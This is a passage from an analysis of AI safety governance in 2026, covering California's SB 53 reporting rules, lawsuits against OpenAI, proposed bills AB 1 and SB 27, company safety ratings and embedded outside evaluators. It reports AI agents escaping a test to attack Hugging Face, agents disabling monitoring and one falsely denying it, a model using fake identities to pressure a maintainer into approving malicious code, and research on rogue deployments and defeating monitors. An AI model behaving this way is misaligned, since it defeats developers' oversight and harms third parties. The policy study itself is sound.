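The second kind depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. The conduct fits well, since the definition includes a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. But the definition also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. No public estimate of the damage from the attack comes near that, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count.

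The most natural reading is that a catastrophic risk "materialises" only when the catastrophe happens, so a near miss is reportable only if it fits one of the other three kinds. Someone could argue instead that the risk materialises as soon as a model escapes control, and that any harm the model then does is reportable.

The fourth kind is the only one that requires neither injury nor large losses. It covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or ...". The deception must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

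The attack meets some of these conditions. The agents got past OpenAI's controls, and a coordinated attack on another company is reasonable evidence of greater risk. The exception for evaluations probably wouldn't apply if the agents found an unintended way out of the test, because a test of what a model can do isn't necessarily designed to make it deceive its developer. OpenAI might still argue that the exception applies because everything began in a test.

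Deception is the difficult condition. A model can escape through a hole in a sandbox without deceiving anyone. Using stolen credentials may have deceived Hugging Face's systems, but the law requires deception of the developer. Unless the agents hid what they were doing from OpenAI, the officials' conclusion follows from the text. The text therefore treats deceiving the developer as more serious than attacking someone else.

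A later incident looks closer to the fourth kind. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. ABC News reported that one of the agents had then falsely denied it. This happened outside an evaluation and involved OpenAI's own monitoring, so the main question would be whether it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The public may never learn whether OpenAI filed a report. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services publishes only anonymous, combined information, starting in January 2027. Hugging Face or any member of the public can also report an incident, but the office isn't obliged to review those reports.

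California had considered a wider definition in SB 1047, which would have covered incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. These included a model acting on its own. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake. The EU's code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches and gives companies five days to report them. It is less certain that the code applied here, because the AI Act's duties concern models that companies put on the European market, and at least one of the models was unreleased.

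### What California did about the attack

The state could investigate even though SB 53 required no report. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September, a month after the office opened a formal investigation. In the November complaint, the Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered the office's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident. A regulator with a right to inspect would have needed to argue less about what the company sent.

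The suit relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Boone reports that Rob Bonta, the attorney general, wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky. Under SB 53, a developer that violates its duties faces only a fine. The older laws therefore let the state seek much more, though it has to prove that OpenAI misled people or endangered the public. SB 53 expressly leaves such laws in place.

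OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit seemed to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had found. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents, which supports Pusateri's point about the industry but doesn't rebut the allegation that OpenAI's statements about its testing were misleading.

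Private groups can't sue under SB 53's penalty clause, so some have also turned to older law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed jointly with Public Citizen and two other groups in November, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the SpaceX companies that now run xAI. It cites cases beyond Hugging Face, such as an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. Under California's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, generally have to show that they lost money or property themselves.

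No fine under SB 53 appears to have become public in the law's first eleven months. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI announced the attack.

### The case for a light law

The best argument for SB 53's design is that legislators don't yet know enough to write a stricter law. Ziosi and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma." A state that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, but if it waits for better evidence, the harm may come first. They see SB 53 as a way to gather that evidence from the companies, which have most of the expertise.

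Two earlier cases support this. Anthropic found that some of its first testing deadlines made its evaluations worse, and xAI's limit on lying depended on a test that one critic considered almost irrelevant to catastrophic risk. If either rule had been in a statute, the company would have had to follow it until legislators changed it. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, also considers SB 53's flexibility a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

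The Hugging Face attack is a problem for this defence because a law meant to produce evidence did not require a report on one of the year's most informative accidents. The "verify" half of "trust but verify" is also weak. SB 53 lets the state receive documents but gives it no new way to test them, and the yearly audits originally planned for the law were dropped. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs to get enough information about serious incidents and strengthen outside evaluation, and they describe the law as a first step.

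Some of the people who worked on the Carnegie report have since taken jobs at AI companies or in the state government. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, now works at Anthropic, and Ball, who was an adviser, works at OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, is at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. These moves show that companies, researchers and the state all recruit from the same small group of people, though they don't discredit the report's analysis.

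Gallagher accepts that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards, but objects to letting the companies write them. Audits alone wouldn't solve this. Gallagher argues that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to comply with.

Gallagher's alternative comes from accounting. In the United States, a specialist non-profit writes the accounting rules, a federal agency supervises it, and companies must follow rules they didn't write. For AI, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that the government set the outcomes it wants and license competing private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Experts could then update the standards without waiting for a new law. But accountants had decades of practice to draw on. Private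 AI regulators might also compete for companies by being lenient, unless the government supervised them closely.

### AB 1 and SB 27

On 7 December 2026, the first day of the new session, California legislators introduced two bills that would give the state much more control. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that Bonta's office, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project sponsor both.

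AB 1, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would overhaul SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *RTFB* as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". The bill would lower the computing threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, the EU's usual starting point. It would also treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, as a catastrophic risk.

Developers would have to assess and address severe threats both before using a model internally and before releasing it. The internal-use requirement would have mattered for the models behind the July attack, since some of the danger arose before any release. State-assigned evaluators would oversee large developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, so the public would no longer depend only on a company's own framework for protection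 from a dangerous model.

SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, addresses the pace of development. It would require companies to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers, and an independent party would verify the figures. OpenAI's pledge to give 20% of its computing power to alignment research was nearly impossible to check because nobody outside the company had such figures.

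The state could also limit computing power for frontier research, require a minimum share for reducing risk, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research. Suppose a company uses 50 of its 100 units of computing power to serve customers, 46 for research and 4 to reduce risk. If the state capped research at 40% and required 10% for reducing risk, the company would have to cut research by at least six units and add at least six to reducing risk.

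One weakness of a percentage cap is that it lets research grow as the company adds computing power. If the company doubled its computing power to 200 units, the same 40% would allow 80 units of research, far more than it was doing before the cap. Mowshowitz reports that a commentator known as Roon liked AB 1 but worried about the use of fractional caps in SB 27. The bill could also allow limits on capability or the speed of progress, which would solve this problem but be harder to measure. Companies would also have a reason to label ordinary research as safety work, and the verifiers would have to distinguish the two.

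Mowshowitz endorsed both bills, but said he would not have endorsed one like SB 27 a year earlier because he feared the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. He expects some people to call the bills regulatory capture, and answers that the bills' main restrictions would fall on the leading companies. Individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also publicly supported the bills, though this doesn't commit their employers.

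Both bills are at the start of the legislative process, and Governor Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will decide whether to sign whatever passes. Congress could intervene first. Newsweek notes that the draft Great American AI Act could conflict with the bills' rules on testing and controlling models.

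## Ratings, change trackers and evaluators inside the companies

Until a bill like AB 1 passes, people who want to check a company's promises have to work with whatever access they can get. Some need only a web browser, while others work in the company's offices on its equipment. Those with closer access learn more, but the company has more say over who they are and what they publish.

### Comparing versions of a policy

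A company can edit a web page without telling anyone, so a tracker has to save a copy before the text changes. Software then compares the saved copy with the new version and marks what the company deleted and added. Lawyers call the marked-up text a redline.

ConductAtlas, a commercial service that monitors AI and software companies' policies, saves each document daily along with a SHA-256 hash, a string of characters calculated from the text. Changing even a comma produces a different hash, so anyone who recorded the original hash can later confirm that nobody has altered the archived copy. When a policy changes, the service identifies the clause that changed and classifies the change by severity, direction and the groups it affects.

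The Midas Project's frontier safety tracker, Watchtower, records both changes to companies' policies and apparent violations of them. Gallagher sorts its recent findings into rules that companies evaded (OpenAI and Google), ignored (xAI) and changed (Anthropic). Redlines show only the changes, so the group had to compare policies with system cards, test scores and company spokespeople's answers to find the apparent violations.

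To show a trend, a tracker has to label each change as stronger, weaker or neutral. Fixing a typing error is neutral, and deleting xAI's 50% limit on dishonesty made its policy weaker. But many edits do several things at once. Suppose a company has this clause:

> Before releasing a model above the threshold, we will have two outside teams attack its safeguards for four weeks.

It replaces the clause with this one:

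> Before releasing a model above the threshold or using it internally, we will have an outside team confirm that its safeguards are adequate.

One careful coder marks the change as weaker because it drops the second team and the four weeks, while another marks it as stronger because the clause now covers internal use and requires the safeguards to pass. Under the old wording, the company could have released the model even if the attackers had got past the safeguards every time.

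The coders would agree more often if they labelled each element separately, but they would still have to decide whether the two gains outweigh the two losses. Even on yes-or-no questions about the White House pledges, Wang and colleagues' scorers differed on about a quarter of their answers, compared with about half if they had guessed at random.

Redlines also don't show when a company moves a promise to another document. OpenAI did not edit its Preparedness Framework when it named a different document as its legal framework in May 2026, so a redline would have shown no change.

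### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven volunteer experts graded each company in six areas and chose for themselves how much weight to give the evidence. The institute averaged their grades.

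The table compares the results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the previous July. A score of 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C. The institute changed some of its indicators between the two, so small differences mean little.

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Grade in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C |
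| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F |

Anthropic's score barely changed in the year it dropped its promise to pause. The index recommends that Anthropic restore the promise, but the company still led in five of the six areas, partly because it publishes more than its rivals. The average score therefore doesn't show the loss of what many people considered Anthropic's most important commitment. The index also covers matters outside the companies' safety frameworks, such as military work, so it doesn't only measure whether companies keep their promises.

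xAI fell furthest. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, and no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release. This fits what happened with Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI released despite a score well over its own limit.

The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, based on evidence collected up to 3 June. Seven weeks later, OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The reviewers worked mainly from public documents and could hardly have known that agents were escaping from OpenAI's tests. But the index did identify a relevant weakness, advising OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before models were used widely within the company.

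Small differences in judgement can change a letter grade. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. If one of the seven reviewers had graded OpenAI a step higher in every area, the company's average would have risen by roughly 0.05, assuming all seven counted equally. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed, and nobody seems to have published a study of the question.

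Confidential grades also make it harder to assess potential conflicts of interest. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53 and received a subpoena from OpenAI in 2025. Nothing suggests that she graded OpenAI unfairly, but readers can't see her grades to check.

Companies also differ in how much they tell the reviewers. Fortune (2025) reported that only five of the eight companies in the winter 2025 edition answered the survey. If a company doesn't answer, reviewers may not be able to tell a missing safeguard from an undisclosed one.

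### How weights decide a ranking

Ratings also depend on how much each subject counts. Suppose Company A scores 90 for testing and 40 for openness, while Company B scores 60 and 65. Company A has the higher average if the two subjects count equally, but Company B does if openness counts twice as much as testing.

| Weights | Company A | Company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing 60%, openness 40% | 70 | 62 |
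| Testing 30%, openness 70% | 55 | 63.5 |

Company A scores higher than Company B if testing counts for more than about 45% of the total, and lower if it counts for less. Changing that weight can therefore reverse their ranking even if neither company changes its practices.

Ratings of the same companies can disagree. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks. In its July 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35% and OpenAI 33%, and no company scored above "weak". Meta came slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, with 22% against 20%, while the AI Safety Index that same month put Google DeepMind far ahead of Meta. SaferAI concentrates on risk management, whereas the index also covers things like information sharing.

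Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* makes such choices easier to challenge by giving a score and a reason for every indicator. For example, Anthropic gets a point for disclosing how it acquired its training data, and the entry quotes the relevant passage of a system card. Readers who disagree can change the score or apply their own weights.

AI Lab Watch, another rating site, was largely the work of Zach Stein-Perlman. He later started a second site that examined companies' claims about their models' safety, and he seems to have stopped updating the ratings. A rating that depends on one volunteer can easily lapse, and an old grade can mislead readers once a company has rewritten its policy.

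No study appears to have measured whether companies behave differently after a bad grade. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions of the index after publishing a more detailed framework, but approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe may also have prompted it to publish. Anthropic had not restored its pause commitment by early December, five months after the index recommended it.

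### What private access can reveal

Anthropic's August risk report shows what readers of public documents can miss. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that METR was allowed to read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2.

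METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement made Anthropic sound surer than it was about a figure close to its own warning threshold, though the statement wasn't false.

An outside review can also improve a company's report. METR criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February report and expected the company to revise the public version. METR published its original review alongside an updated one so that readers could see its opinion of the report as first written.

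Reviewers' access varies. For an earlier review of a report on sabotage risk, METR read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

METR's work before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 was more limited. METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and scores that Anthropic supplied on 212 benchmarks. METR might not have noticed if Anthropic had left out an unfavourable benchmark. METR also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

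### A pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and explained how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment, but could not make it highly resistant to the company's security measures.

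The companies could not veto the report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could remove non-public information about themselves, and they could leave without public notice any time before approving any of that information for release. The report covers four companies, and the public would not know if a fifth had joined and dropped out.

METR openly described how its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It did not contest most redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, which a customer or regulator would most want when deciding which company is safest.

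### Government institutes and yearly checks

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test frontier models. Taxpayers fund them, so they don't depend on the companies for money, but they have largely relied on voluntary agreements for access.

Evaluators' tests can expose conduct that policy documents don't show. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had created fake identities during a test by the UK institute and used them to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

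Anthropic's yearly outside check of its procedures is narrower. It could easily catch a late report or a missing board approval, but might miss a badly designed test that was run on time.

Anthropic chooses who reviews its risk reports, subject to approval by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has argued that requiring outside review more broadly isn't feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. GovAI accepts that this may be true, but thinks a firm commitment to use such organisations would encourage people to create them.

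AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is trying to build that profession. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, founded it. In January 2026 AVERI proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, outsiders test a company's models with limited access, much as they do now. The highest is supposed to provide evidence strong enough for an international treaty.

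The levels describe how much confidence an audit gives, not how safe the company is. An auditor could establish with great confidence that a company follows a very weak policy.

### Evaluators at desks inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei called for embedded evaluators at every frontier developer and committed Anthropic to admitting them immediately. He asked for the evaluators to verify that companies keep their safety commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess how companies train their models as well as the finished products (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*).

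Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing only the finished model isn't enough. The Hugging Face attack happened long before the usual final test. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which can't be assessed by testing the model alone. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in normal use.

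Anthropic announced on 18 September that it would work with the consulting firm Accenture. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that METR staff had started to receive employee-like access. It also named SecureBio as an evaluator and said Anthropic was in early discussions with Hugging Face.

Anthropic has given six people from METR new internal access, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

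METR began working inside Anthropic on 12 August, before Amodei made the commitment. Over eleven weeks, it used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to interview about fifteen Anthropic employees and examine internal data for the November study of how fast the company was improving its models.

| Type of check | Who pays | Who chooses the checker | Who can publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
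| Watchtower | The Midas Project | Nobody, because it needs no permission | The Midas Project |
| AI Safety Index | The Future of Life Institute, with volunteer reviewers | The institute | The institute |
| METR's summary on Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic did not pay | Anthropic | METR, after Anthropic could edit the text |
| METR's November study | Anthropic paid no fee but supplied free tokens (model use) | Anthropic | METR, with redactions by Anthropic |
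| Accenture | Accenture and Anthropic | Anthropic | No common rules yet |

METR also seeks donations to pay for its work, and it has set out its plans for 2026 to potential supporters (METR, 2025). Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic involves far more money. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it benefits when customers trust the models.

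Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include having no equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

### What the evaluators could not say or finish

Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can remove confidential information from its reports. In the November study, METR included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing items included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks that might slow AI research down. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic to get the full report.

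Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. The public knows this because METR disclosed it. California's SB 27 would require companies to report how they divide their computing power between the two.

Gyges argues that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. He also cites METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it shares an office building with some of them. An accountant with such close ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

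In another example from the November study, Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined it. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. These disclosures help readers judge the work, but METR still depends on Anthropic's permission.

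METR contradicted Anthropic on the research threshold, which is evidence that METR can still be useful. Gyges wrote his criticism seven weeks before METR published that finding. But Anthropic could tolerate the disagreement because crossing the threshold did not require the company to stop. Nobody yet knows how the arrangement would work if an evaluator's finding could delay a valuable model.

### Whether other companies have followed

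No other frontier developer appears to have publicly given an outside team the same kind of standing access. OpenAI came closest when it let METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control, spend three weeks trying to defeat the systems that monitor its internal agents. They found weaknesses in the systems as they were up to and including 21 July, the day OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

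Google and Meta took part in METR's spring pilot, which ended after the assessment. Apollo says it has taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator.

The White House Accord calls for outside auditors or evaluators but doesn't require them to work inside the companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A company could meet that deadline by hiring a firm that reviews documents a few times a year.

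### How far the comparison with auditing holds

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. A bank can't remove its supervisor, who represents an authority that can order the bank to change. METR can only publish what it finds, and Anthropic decides how long METR stays. AB 1 would make evaluators more like bank supervisors by having the state assign them.

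Financial auditors are a closer match in one respect, because the companies they audit pay them. But they apply accounting rules set outside the company, while an auditor of Anthropic's compliance framework would only check whether Anthropic followed its own rules.

Auditors of AI companies also lack settled ways to measure the risk, whereas two accountants reading the same invoice usually agree on its contents. METR and Anthropic examined much of the same internal data but disagreed over whether AI progress had doubled, partly because METR and Anthropic's researchers found several plausible interpretations for much of the redacted evidence.

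Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to prove or disprove. She therefore thinks talk of verification is premature. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, testing different explanations and publishing as much of their evidence as possible. Researchers elsewhere could then judge the investigators as well as the companies, and rival companies could learn which safety practices work.

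Her example is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which included an appendix on its methods but not the prompts or code. Redactions left the November study well short of that ideal. Investors don't see an auditor's working papers either, but they know roughly which rules the auditor applied and can sue if the audit was negligent. AI has no comparable rules, so the public has more reason to ask for the evidence itself.

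Three federal bills would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations for advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. According to Hashim and colleagues, none would override stronger state laws. If one passes, the regulator will have to decide which evaluation results count as failing.
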